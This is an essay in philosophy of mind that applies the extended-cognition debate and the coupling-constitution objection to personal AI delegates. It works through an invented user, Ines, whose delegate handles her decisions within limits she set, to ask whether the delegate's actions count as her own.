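# The coupling-constitution objection applied to personal AI delegates

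## Coupling, constitution and the AI delegate

The coupling-constitution objection is an argument in the philosophy of mind against extended cognition, the thesis that some thinking consists partly of things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone. Defenders point to how closely people work with their tools. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that close causal contact with a mind does not make a thing part of that mind. Robert Rupert, another critic, defends embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on outside things but takes place within the organism.

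Both sides developed their positions using the examples of notebooks, calculators and pencils. Technology companies now sell personal AI delegates, which differ from these tools in that they make decisions and take actions for one person, the principal, often without asking first. If a tool can become part of its user, the delegate's actions may also be the principal's. If it cannot, the principal has handed the decision to something else.

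### Otto's notebook

The modern debate starts from a thought experiment in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, decides to go, finds in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there too.

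Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Most of anyone's beliefs are stored in memory this way until something calls for them. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook, and that the belief was partly in the notebook.

They argue that a piece of information is a belief because of the role it plays, which is to be available when the person needs it and to guide action together with the person's desires. Otto's notebook entry plays that role. The obvious difference is that Inga's information is inside her head, but ruling out Otto's entry on that ground alone would assume the point in dispute. They conclude that the entry is one of his beliefs and that part of his mind is outside his body.

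Clark and Chalmers also argue that it is simpler to explain Otto's walk by his belief that the museum is on 53rd Street than by his belief that the address is in his notebook, together with what the notebook says. The second explanation would make the notebook an extra step in explaining nearly everything Otto does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They then imagine a Twin Otto, the same as Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. The two men act differently because their notebooks differ, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that their beliefs differ too.

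Much of the article deals with supposed differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memories when she sleeps. Otto has to read his information, but the robot in *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in its visual field, and these are still memories. In each case, the reply is to find an inner memory with the same supposed defect and point out that it still supports belief.

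Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "belief" in a wider sense that covers Otto, because they think the wider notion explains more. They do not claim that the ordinary use of the word already covers him. The dispute is therefore partly about which notion of belief better explains what people do, and an opponent who only reports that she would never use the word that way has not answered their argument.

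Nor does every written record qualify. Clark and Chalmers pick out the features that make Otto's case a clear one, and three of them have become known as the trust-and-glue conditions:

- The resource is reliably available. Otto always has the notebook with him, and where it bears on what he is doing he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He endorses it automatically. On reading "53rd Street" he sets off, without first checking whether the notebook is right.

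"The Extended Mind" also mentions a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past and the entry is there because he did. The paper leaves the status of this feature open because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them, for instance through subliminal perception. The conditions also come in degrees. An address book that its owner often forgets to consult is a less clear case than Otto's notebook, the internet as a whole probably fails for most people, and cases in between may have no definite answer.

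Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not lie partly in another person, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. They suggest that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, and that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold the person's beliefs about their favourite meals. An AI delegate resembles the secretary more than the notebook.

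### A bicycle, its wheel and the road

Three words carry most of the argument from here on, and a bicycle ride illustrates all of them.

Coupling is regular two-way causal influence between a person and something outside the body. A rider is coupled to her bicycle when she turns the handlebars and shifts her weight, feels the bicycle tilt, and corrects. Constitution is being a part of something, as the front wheel is part of the bicycle, rather than only causing changes in it. Dependence is needing something in order to function without having it as a part. The bicycle depends on the road in this sense, because it needs a surface to roll on.

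Neither constant contact nor easy removal settles whether one thing is part of another. A bicycle's tyre presses on the road throughout a ride without making the road part of the bicycle, and the front wheel is part of the bicycle while it is attached, even though a mechanic can take it off in a minute.

Both camps can accept that Otto and his notebook are coupled, and that he would be in trouble without it. They disagree over whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind, as a wheel is part of a bicycle, or something outside it that he relies on, as a bicycle relies on a road. Otto's dependence on the notebook does little to settle this, because a bicycle needs both its front wheel and a road to go anywhere.

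### Part of a process, of a mind, or of an agent

"The tool is part of the user" can mean at least three things. Clark and Chalmers defend all of them in one short article, which is one reason people conflate them.

The most modest claim is that a tool is part of a particular cognitive process, such as remembering, working something out or deciding. Clark and Chalmers use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it in the head takes about 1,000. Players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if the implant's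 rotation would count as part of the player's thinking, the computer's should too. Their general rule, often called the parity principle, is that a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does something that everyone would accept as part of that process if it happened in the head.

A bolder claim is that the tool is part of a mind, meaning that some of a person's lasting beliefs or desires are partly in it. Clark and Chalmers grant that the Tetris argument does not establish this, because some processing might happen on the screen while every belief, desire and experience stayed in the brain. They use the Otto example to argue for the bolder claim. The philosopher Brie Gertler also divides their argument into a part about processing and a part about particular beliefs, and she regards the second as more contentious.

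Clark and Chalmers' boldest claim is about the agent, the one who acts and to whom the actions belong. They make the case for it in a single paragraph, with much less argument than they give for Otto's belief about the museum. A person's standing beliefs are part of who that person is, they argue, and some of Otto's are in his notebook, so Otto himself is best regarded as a system made of an organism and a notebook. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. But the notebook in their example never does anything, and Otto walks to the museum himself. A reader could therefore accept everything they say about Otto and still not know what to say about a tool that goes to the museum on his behalf.

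With a delegate, the three claims are easy to distinguish. Suppose a woman wonders whether she is free on Thursday, and her delegate searches her calendar. The search might be part of her process of working out the answer. The delegate also holds a note that she hates early flights, which might be one of her standing preferences and so part of her mind. Now suppose the delegate cancels a 6 a.m. booking while she is asleep. The claim that *she* cancelled it, through a part of herself, is about the agent, and neither of the other two claims obviously implies it.

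### What delegates do in 2026

Products that at least partly fit the definition reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta's launch announcement of 8 September, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It keeps a lasting memory of the user, including details mentioned only once, and uses it to make unrequested suggestions. The user decides whether the agent may only read mail or also send it. The agent fills in forms, negotiates prices and pays with a one-time card number. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* reports that it can also add and move calendar events, and Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* reports that it can telephone businesses in the United States to book a haircut or get a quote.

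Muse does some of this without asking, though less than the word "delegate" may suggest. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program, Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that lower-risk tasks go ahead without a fresh request if the user has already authorised them. Meta executives told Axios that Muse does not ask every time because people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex, which would make the approvals of little use. Users can consult a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

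OpenAI's Dots, announced later the same month, also run continuously in the background. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026), users can write rules that set which actions a Dot may take independently, which need approval and which are forbidden. When a Dot does research without being asked, it uses read-only connections, so it cannot send or change anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds an unsent invoice and prepares it for the user to approve. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and gave those in the United States a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT, again with the user's approval.

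Personal AI delegates look like better candidates for coupling than Otto's notebook. The notebook holds what Otto puts in it, whereas a delegate builds a model of its principal and acts on that model. Its actions change what the principal sees and does next, which in turn changes the model. Zhao (2026) goes further in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, arguing that AI systems in sustained causal coupling with a user pass from modelling that user's thinking to constituting part of it. Zhao grants, however, that most of the personal "skills" people now write for AI agents are static descriptions of a person.

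### Ines and her 200 decisions

The following case and its numbers are invented, because real products change from month to month and their makers do not publish counts of this kind. The case recurs throughout.

Ines has used a delegate for long enough that it knows her habits well. It has access to her mail, her calendar and a payment card, and it handles 200 decisions a week. She has sorted them by kind:

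- It takes 150 alone. It declines invitations that clash with something more important, moves a dental appointment, reorders coffee and lets a trial subscription lapse. Ines can read about these afterwards in a log, and mostly does not.
- It drafts 40 that she considers and approves, such as a reply to a difficult client or the choice between two flats for a holiday. She really does consider them, and sometimes changes the draft.
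- It leaves 10 to her. Whether to apply for a new job is one of them, and what to write to her brother is another.

The sorting resembles the rules that Dots users can set. The 150 go further than Muse as Meta describes it, since Muse would ask before buying the coffee. Ines has given a wider authorisation in advance.

The 10 are plainly her own decisions. The 40 partly resemble Otto's trip to the museum, because Ines takes in material from an outside source and then acts on it. With the 150, she takes in nothing before the delegate acts. She wanted a delegate and set its limits, and its choices reflect what it has stored about her, but when it declines an invitation she may be asleep or thinking about something else. The trust-and-glue conditions would need some adapting to cover these cases, because they describe a person who retrieves information and endorses it, and here Ines retrieves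 nothing.

On Friday, Ines might say "I turned down the conference" or "My delegate turned it down for me." Either would be natural in ordinary conversation, and her choice of words doesn't settle whether, when the delegate takes the 150, she acts through a part of herself or something she depends on acts for her.

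## The case that a delegate becomes part of the person

The most developed argument that Ines acts through a part of herself starts from functionalism, a general theory of mind. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a memory or a pain because of its causes, its effects and how it combines with the person's other states, whatever it is made of. An alien with green slime in place of neurons could still believe that it was raining, provided something in the slime played the same role as that belief does in a human being.

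*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) argues that if a mental state can occur in different materials, it can also occur partly outside the body. Clark had already named this position extended functionalism, and Wheeler defends it against several critics.

### The functionalist argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state is the mental state it is because of the role it plays in a system. The role consists of the state's causal relations to the system's inputs, its outputs and its other states.
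2. Different materials can fill the same role.
3. Nothing in the description of a role says where the thing that fills it must be.
4. So if something outside the body fills the role of a belief in a person's cognitive system, it is one of that person's beliefs.
5. Some outside things do fill such roles. Otto's notebook entry about the museum is the standard example.

The first step differs slightly from textbook functionalism. Functionalists traditionally spoke of sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, which suggests that the mind ends at the eyes, ears and muscles. On that wording, Otto's notebook is outside his mind before the argument begins, because he has to look at it. Wheeler instead speaks of whatever goes into and comes out of the system, and leaves open where the system ends. He thinks nothing essential to functionalism requires the narrower wording.

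Wheeler agrees with the critics that depending on a tool is not enough to make it part of a person's thinking. Most people need pen and paper to multiply large numbers, because writing down the intermediate results turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones. Even if no unaided brain could do the multiplication, Wheeler says, that would show only that the thinking depends on the paper. The extended view is that the paper, the moving hand and the brain form one cognitive system, and that each does part of the thinking.

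Suppose Ines's delegate holds a note that she hates early flights. A dislike stored in her brain would lead her to turn down a 6 a.m. departure, would be outweighed if the later flight cost three times as much, and would fade if she came to enjoy mornings. If the note works the same way, a functionalist has no good reason to deny that it is one of her preferences. A capable delegate can turn down early flights and weigh her dislike against the price, but the note may stay unchanged for months after her tastes have changed.

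### How alike the roles must be

Whether that delay matters depends on how closely an outside state has to match an inner one. Rupert requires a close match. One of his examples is the generation effect, in which people remember a pair of words better when they make up the link between the words themselves. Some combinations of person and notebook will not show this effect, for instance when the experimenter wrote the linking sentences. Rupert takes such differences as evidence that notebooks and memories are different kinds of thing.

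Wheeler replies by imagining a patient whose memory is entirely in her head. She stores and recalls what she needs when she needs it, but she shows no generation effect. No psychologist would say that she had no memory. The effect therefore isn't necessary for memory, and a notebook that lacks it may still count as memory.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands saw a stalemate between Rupert and his opponents. Rupert assumes a functionalism that includes the fine detail of human psychology, his opponents assume a looser one, and each side can accuse the other of assuming its conclusion. Wheeler thinks the patient's case resolves this, because it gives people a reason to prefer the looser version whatever they think of notebooks. It also answers the complaint that a looser notion of memory would be too vague to explain anything, since psychologists would already be using that notion when they studied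 her as a case of memory.

The example shows that memory does not require the generation effect. But human memory has many such features, including typical patterns of forgetting and of interference between old and new learning. Someone who lacked one of them would still have a memory, but it does not follow that something lacking all of them would.

Adams and Aizawa have a different reason for locating thought inside the head. They accept that other materials could in principle support thinking, but conjecture that only neurons in fact do, because a process as distinctive as thinking should have an equally distinctive physical basis. Wheeler answers that humans and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but these enzymes differ in structure and work by different chemical reactions. This refutes the general principle, though the conjecture about neurons could still be true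 for some other reason.

A loose standard, in turn, counts too much as part of the mind, a problem critics call cognitive bloat. The philosopher Mark Sprevak gives the example of a desktop computer with a program that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead. The computer's owner never runs the program. If a Martian had the same program in its head, Sprevak argues, the program would be part of the Martian's mind even if the Martian never used it. By the parity principle, the program on the desktop would then be part of its owner's mind, which is absurd.

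Wheeler denies that the program would count in the Martian's case either, because moving something into a head does not make it mental. This claim requires an account of what makes a process cognitive wherever it is, which he relies on but does not supply in the paper. Clark would base such an account on ordinary judgments about what counts as thinking, but Wheeler wants a scientific theory because he believes ordinary judgments favour whatever is inside the head.

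The missing account matters more for a delegate than for a notebook. The language model behind Ines's delegate can probably calculate Mayan dates and do thousands of other things she will never ask of it. A sensible defender would claim that only the components that guide her life, such as the stored preferences and the routines for handling her mail, are part of her, and would need a principle to justify that boundary.

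One part of Wheeler's 2010 defence looks less hypothetical now. He imagined carrying a mobile device that ran a neural network, software that copes with unfamiliar cases and still works tolerably when its input is poor. Some theorists think that any thinking system needs these abilities, and that they depend on fine details of how the network's units affect one another. Wheeler argued that such details could be outside the body too. But he assumed that the device was already part of his cognitive system, which is still an open question for Ines's delegate.

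### Tools that do what a brain does not

A second argument, from Richard Menary and John Sutton, avoids the matching problem by defending extended cognition without the parity principle. They argue that a tool can belong to a cognitive process because it contributes something the brain does not. *From computers to cultivation* calls this the complementarity principle. One of its examples is devices that turn visual information into sound or touch so that blind people can explore their surroundings.

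Rupert's evidence does little to weaken this version. People keep notebooks because, unlike memories, old entries stay intact and separate from new ones. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe the inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

That description depends mostly on the word "integrated". A taxi does something that its passenger's legs cannot, but nobody thinks the taxi is part of her body, so the defenders must say what integration consists of. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some theorists, such as Wheeler, look to the tool's causal role, and others to how a person physically handles it. Menary's account of writing takes the second approach. In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) summarises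 Menary as holding that writing is part of a person's cognitive system because working with symbols on a page makes new kinds of reasoning possible. Sutton makes a similar case for remembering, which he thinks people often do together, in which case the group partly constitutes the memory.

Ines's work on the 40 drafts she considers is close to the handling Menary describes. She moves a sentence, deletes a promise she doesn't want to make, rereads the reply and discovers what she wants to tell the client. She handles none of the 150 decisions that the delegate makes alone. The delegate does complement her by doing something she could not, comparing every invitation with her whole calendar at three in the morning. But without integration, it is only providing a useful service.

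### What defenders say of generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clark argues that people have always built outside resources into their thinking and that generative AI is a further case. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) try to describe what is new about it in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. They propose the term "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person steers from within and what an outside process supplies. Ines might accept a sentence that the delegate suggests, find that it expresses her view better than anything she had in mind, and build the rest of the letter around it. It would then be hard to say whether the letter's intention came from her or from the delegate.

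Noller makes the larger claim that people can have an "extension relation" with AI systems, in which the systems are "co-constitutive of human cognition and action". He adds this relation to Don Ihde's list of the ways people relate to technology: they see through glasses, read a thermometer, face a computer as something other than themselves, and ignore the machines humming in the background. Noller treats language models differently from notebooks mainly because the models respond to their users, and so take part in how people work out what to do. He doesn't think the models set their own goals, and he attributes any purposes they seem to have to the practices in which people use them.

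Much of Noller's support, though, is that AI systems influence people by filtering what they see and changing which actions they consider. Advertising does the same, and no one concludes that a billboard is part of a passer-by. Adams and Aizawa call this kind of inference, from influencing a person to being part of that person, a fallacy, although Clark replies that defenders never rested their case on coupling alone.

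*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) asks whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. The three researchers split 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all, into short passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them with the question to a language model. The researchers call the model, together with the passages it receives, Digital Andy. Like Otto, the model answers with the help of a record outside itself.

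The model did not always need the record. When asked who Otto was, the bare model commented on the Germanic origins of the name. Once instructed to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly without the database, presumably because its training data included Clark's work. Smart and colleagues argue that an outside record can still count when the same information is also inside. They imagine Inga looking up the museum's address in a notebook although she could have remembered it. If the notebook guides her on that occasion, they see no reason to treat it differently from Otto's. Similarly, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may use paper, and the paper's status does not depend on whether she could have managed without it. This helps the case for delegates, because Ines could decline her invitations herself.

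A second, more serious difference is that Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy relies on the app to search and hand over the results. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although a note says that this is the lead author's view and that the three authors disagree about how much the point matters. Newer models that start their own searches would not have this problem.

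Ines's case does not fit the same test neatly, because the delegate starts the process in her 150 decisions. Smart and colleagues discuss George, a helper who looks things up for Otto. They think George could perhaps be part of the network that supports Otto's beliefs if he responds to Otto's requests, or watches him and anticipates what he will need. Ines's delegate also anticipates her needs, but George brings the information back to Otto, who then acts on it. According to the paper, in the clearest cases of extension a person starts the process and its results affect what that person does. When the delegate declines an invitation on its own, Ines does not start the process on that occasion, and she may never hear the result.

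### The conditions applied to the delegate

The trust-and-glue conditions offer another test, and one that does not require the delegate to resemble a brain.

The delegate is at least as reliably available as Otto's notebook. It runs at all hours, and Ines seldom handles her calendar or mail without it. Its maker could withdraw it or change how it works, but Clark and Chalmers already allow that someone might steal the notebook.

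The delegate only partly meets the condition of easy access. Ines can ask it whether she is free on Thursday and get an answer in seconds, and she can open the log. She can't so easily find out why it ranked one engagement above another, because the ranking depends partly on how a language model works. A defender could reply that she can't inspect her own neurons either. That is true, but people can usually bring their preferences to mind when asked, and Ines might be surprised by some of those the delegate acts on.

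Whether she automatically endorses what the delegate gives her depends on how she uses it. When she asks about Thursday, she believes the answer at once, as Otto believes his notebook. But she reads the 40 drafts critically and sometimes changes them. By this condition, the drafts she takes the most trouble over are the least likely to be part of her mind, even though they have the best claim under the handling test.

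Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, think the condition of automatic endorsement rules out any language model that people use well. Models often sound certain when they are wrong, so a sensible user checks them, and a model that its user checks is in their words "consulted, not extended". They prefer the looser term "AI extender", which does not require automatic endorsement. But their argument is about how people ought to use models, and someone who uses one unwisely can still meet the condition. Ines would meet it if she trusted every draft without reading it closely, even if that harmed her. The argument is also weaker when the delegate merely repeats a calendar entry than when the model composes advice.

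For the 150 that Ines doesn't see beforehand, a defender might count her standing authorisation as endorsement given in advance. But she has endorsed a general arrangement covering decisions that nobody has yet made, much like the authorisation people give a good secretary, whereas Otto endorses a particular address as he reads it.

Clark and Chalmers left open whether the person must also have consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past. The delegate's note that Ines hates early flights meets this condition if she told the delegate so, but not if the delegate inferred it from two bookings she had changed. In that case, she may not even know that the note exists.

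### From her thinking to her acting

Suppose the argument so far succeeds, and the calendar and notes are part of Ines's mind. When the delegate uses them to decline an invitation, has Ines declined it?

In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) tries to supply the missing step by extending Clark and Chalmers' theory from thinking to action. He argues that people realise their purposes through actions, and that AI systems can also serve to realise those purposes, so he regards such systems as an extension of human agency. On this account, the delegate extends Ines's agency when it declines the invitation and so protects the free evening she wanted. But a human secretary could decline it for the same reason, and that would be the secretary's act on Ines's behalf. Serving her purposes is therefore not enough to make the act hers in the sense at issue. Noller needs a relevant difference between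 the delegate and the secretary, and the obvious candidate is his claim that the machine has no goals of its own.

The parity principle does not show that the delegate's behaviour is Ines's own action either. If everything the delegate does happened inside her head while she slept, some part of her brain would weigh the invitation, move her fingers and send the reply. Most people would agree that this process was in her, and perhaps that it was a kind of thinking. Far fewer would readily say that she had turned the invitation down, just as they hesitate over what people do when they sleepwalk. So even a process that is plainly part of a person can produce behaviour that is not clearly her action, and a defender has to say what else is required for it to be hers.

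Control is a natural answer, and Clark's picture of extended minds points towards it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him as writing that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. That describes Otto, and Ines when she works on a draft, but in the 150 decisions the delegate is more active than she is. The same article suggests that the internet makes possible systems without a human being at their centre, and calls this human-extended machine cognition. Anyone who says that Ines and her delegate form a single system must therefore explain why her mind extends into the delegate, rather than the delegate's processing extending into her.

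The defender can answer that Ines chose the delegate, set its limits and can switch it off. This is a good reason for putting her at the centre, but an employer chooses and controls an assistant in much the same way, and the assistant is not part of the employer.

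## Adams and Aizawa's objection that coupling does not make a part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) with a joke about Clark's view. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and give Clark's answer as "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Ines's control over her delegate is another causal connection between them, like her trust in it and her reliance on it. Adams and Aizawa deny that any number of such connections could by themselves make the delegate part of her mind.

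Clark holds that when a mathematician works out a sum on paper, the pencil and paper can be part of her cognitive processing. Adams and Aizawa think he wrongly infers this from how closely the person and the tools work together. They call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

### Nerves, kidneys and thermostats

Adams and Aizawa's examples come from outside the philosophy of mind. A motor nerve releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract. The nerve is coupled to the muscle but is not part of it, and releasing the chemical is not part of contracting. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, had already used the example of the kidneys, which filter the blood that the heart pumps to them. The heart constantly affects the filtering, but the filtering takes place only in the kidneys.

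In another example from the 2001 paper, influence runs both ways, as it does between Ines and her delegate. A strip of two metals in a thermostat expands as it warms, which switches on the air conditioning. The room cools, and the strip contracts again. The strip and the room affect each other, but the room does not expand.

These cases show that coupling does not guarantee parthood, but they leave open whether some particular kind of coupling does. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) quotes a 2013 article in which Kagan and Lassiter make the related point that two properties can differ even though one guarantees the other. Having kidneys is different from being a chordate, a member of the group of animals that includes the vertebrates, but it could still be a law of nature that everything with kidneys is a chordate. So pointing out that coupling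 and constitution are different relations does not by itself refute Clark.

Even so, the defenders have to say which kind of coupling makes a part, and why the thermostat is not coupled to the room in that way. Clark and Chalmers tried to do this with the trust-and-glue conditions. Adams and Aizawa reply that if a man always carried a rock, used it often and trusted it implicitly, Clark would have to count the rock as part of the man's memory. The example is unfair, since a rock stores nothing that the man could look up or endorse. But it illustrates their main complaint, that Clark's conditions cover how a person treats a thing and not what goes on inside it.

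### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a process is cognitive depends on what goes on inside it. They want a mark of the cognitive, meaning whatever distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They take learning, remembering, perceiving and thinking as clear cases, and propose two conditions that every cognitive process must meet. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they do not claim that their two conditions are a complete theory.

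One of Adams and Aizawa's conditions is that every cognitive process must involve some non-derived content, which is content that does not get its meaning from anyone's agreement. The word "dog" has derived content because it means dogs by agreement among English speakers, and a stop sign gets its meaning in a similar way. They say a thought about a dog has its meaning without any such agreement.

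To support this, Adams and Aizawa argue that the meaning of brain states does not normally come from convention. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can see which flag they are talking about, but nobody can pick out the right neurons in advance to decide that their firing will mean surrender.

Clark objected that some mental images have conventional meanings. A person reasoning about sets may picture two overlapping circles, and the overlap stands for shared members only because mathematicians adopted that convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but that Clark gives no reason to think it also gives the mental image its meaning. At most, they say, the convention is part of the image's history. Similarly, nobody would have mental images of cars if cars had not been invented, but a mental image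 of a car does not represent a car by convention.

The other condition concerns how a process works. Adams and Aizawa argue that mature sciences group things by their underlying causes. Francis Bacon listed the sun's rays, rubbed bodies, damp hay and horse dung together as hot things, but no single theory turned out to explain them all. Adams and Aizawa expect cognitive science to sort processes by their causes too. Human memory follows regularities, such as people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. They doubt that any interesting regularities cover people together with photo albums, address books, palmtop computers and strings tied around fingers, because these work in too many different ways.

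Otto's notebook meets neither condition. Its writing has derived meaning, and Otto looks up an address by turning pages and reading, which Inga does not do when she remembers. In the Tetris example, the shapes on the screen are the ones the player has to fit together, so they do not even represent those shapes.

Neither condition requires cognition to happen in the head. Adams and Aizawa accept Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, and they think cognition could have extended beyond the body, as digestion does in some animals. Some spiders, for example, inject enzymes into their prey and later suck out the partly digested contents. But Adams and Aizawa say human thinking happens to take place only in the brain, a view they call contingent intracranialism. A new kind of tool could refute this view, because they don't define thinking as something that happens in a skull.

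### Clark's reply

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the pencil joke with a parody in which a V4 neuron thinks there is a spiral pattern in front of it because it is coupled to a monkey. V4 is a brain area involved in vision. No single neuron in it thinks anything, but the neuron is still part of the system the monkey sees with. So the fact that a pencil can't think doesn't show that it isn't part of anyone's thinking.

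Clark says that he and Chalmers used coupling to show when an object is part of a cognitive system and when the system merely uses it, not to show that the object is cognitive by itself. He finds it barely intelligible to call a mere part cognitive by itself. He agrees that not just any coupling makes an object part of the system, and says that is why they set out the trust-and-glue conditions. In his view, information that meets these conditions is part of the system because it is ready to guide what a person does, much as a stored memory is.

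Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that only some things are suited by their nature to be parts of a mind, a suitable thing could still belong to one mind, to another, or to none. Clark says it is hard to see what could decide which, except some kind of coupling, now or in the past. So Adams and Aizawa would need coupling too, even with a complete theory of what makes a process cognitive (a "mark of the cognitive").

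His answer about content also relies on the difference between a whole and its parts. Perhaps every moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, but it does not follow that every part of the agent can. In the same way, a cognitive process may need some non-derived content without needing it in every part. When Otto reads the address and sets off, his brain supplies the non-derived content and the notebook supplies the derived content.

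Clark also imagines Martians who can store pictures of printed text in their heads and read them later. The text has only conventional meaning, but he thinks people would readily count the store as part of a Martian's mind, even when the Martian was not reading from it. If so, only prejudice in favour of the skull would lead them to treat Otto's notebook differently. Adams and Aizawa could deny that the store is part of the Martian's mind. They already agree that location does not determine whether something is part of a mind, so they could describe the store as a notebook that happens to be inside the head.

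### Part of a system and part of a person

Clark is right about the pencil, because a part of a thinker need not be a thinker. But the objection does not depend on the joke about it. Aizawa (2010) points out in *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* that "constitutes a cognitive process" has two meanings. It can mean being among the parts that give rise to a cognitive process, or being a cognitive process, as when someone says that a remark constitutes a good answer. Clark defends a claim of the first kind about notebooks, but much of what Adams and Aizawa say is aimed at claims of the second kind.

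The blog post *Extended cognitive processes* notes that a computing system includes parts that do no computing, such as the fan. Adams and Aizawa are willing to accept that a cognitive system might likewise include things outside the body, but they deny that any cognition takes place there. Clark could therefore be right that Ines's delegate belongs to her cognitive system without having shown that any of her thinking happens in the delegate. He claims more than this, since he says that Otto's belief is itself partly in the notebook.

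It is also unclear which system the delegate would belong to. Piredda, who defends extended cognition, observes that a nerve and a muscle can belong to a single neuromuscular system although neither is part of the other. She means this as a point against Adams and Aizawa, but it also makes it harder to argue that the delegate is part of Ines. The delegate and Ines might likewise form a larger system without the delegate being part of her. Clark writes of incorporation into "some cognitive system, such as a human agent", but a critic can grant that there is a system and still ask whether it is the human agent.

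Coupling may not be the only way to settle what belongs to whom. Rupert would ask whether a mechanism belongs to the lasting, integrated set that a person uses for many different tasks. Clark might reply that such integration is itself a kind of coupling, in which case they would disagree about which kind matters.

Aizawa returned to the charge in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2010). He thinks most people now recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but that defenders of extended cognition underestimate how often such arguments still appear in their literature. Noller's argument from AI systems' influence on their users may be a recent example. Clark's argument about Otto is not of this kind, because it rests on the role the notebook entry plays.

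Piredda goes further and accepts the step from coupling to constitution. Psychologists, she says, have traditionally taken the boundary of the individual as given and studied what goes on inside it. Once they drop that assumption, they have to find the boundary by looking at causal connections, so coupling becomes their main guide to what makes up a mind. On her account, what Adams and Aizawa call a fallacy is the theory they oppose.

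Piredda does not think that every coupling is enough. The coupling has to be reliable, and what a person produces has to come back to them and carry their thinking further. She takes this second requirement from Clark's work on gesture, in which people who gesture while they talk affect their own thinking as well as their listeners'. Ines's 40 drafts meet the requirement well, because each revision comes back to her and can change what she wants to say. The 150 decisions that the delegate takes alone meet it poorly, because the delegate uses what Ines once told it about her tastes to decline invitations, and little of this comes back to her. Piredda's defence is therefore strongest for the decisions that Ines herself considers, and weakest for those whose ownership is in doubt.

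### Whether there is a fact to find

Don Ross and James Ladyman, two philosophers of science, think that Adams and Aizawa rely on a distinction that mature sciences do without. *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2015) summarises their argument that people think of things as "made of" other things because they are used to containers and their contents, a picture physics has left behind. Water's wetness and conductivity come from processes that take a short but real time, so physicists do not treat it as a substance whose constituents they could list separately from its causes. Economists distinguish variables internal to a model from external ones, but draw the line differently for different purposes.

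Ross and Ladyman conclude that there is no general fact about what is and isn't a cognitive system (quoted in Kersten 2016, a commentary on *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*). On their view, researchers should draw the boundary wherever it helps them most. An economist studying household spending might therefore treat Ines and her delegate as one unit, while a neurologist studying her memory might not, and neither would be mistaken.

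Kersten disagrees, using the example of the board game Rush Hour, in which players slide toy vehicles around a crowded board. A player might solve a puzzle by picturing the moves, or by moving the pieces and looking at the results. Kersten says these methods involve different cognitive systems, one internal and the other spread across brain, body and board, and that there is a fact about which one a player is using. Ross and Ladyman could agree that the methods differ, but we cannot tell from a player's repeated moving and looking whether the board is part of her cognitive system or a tool she uses skilfully.

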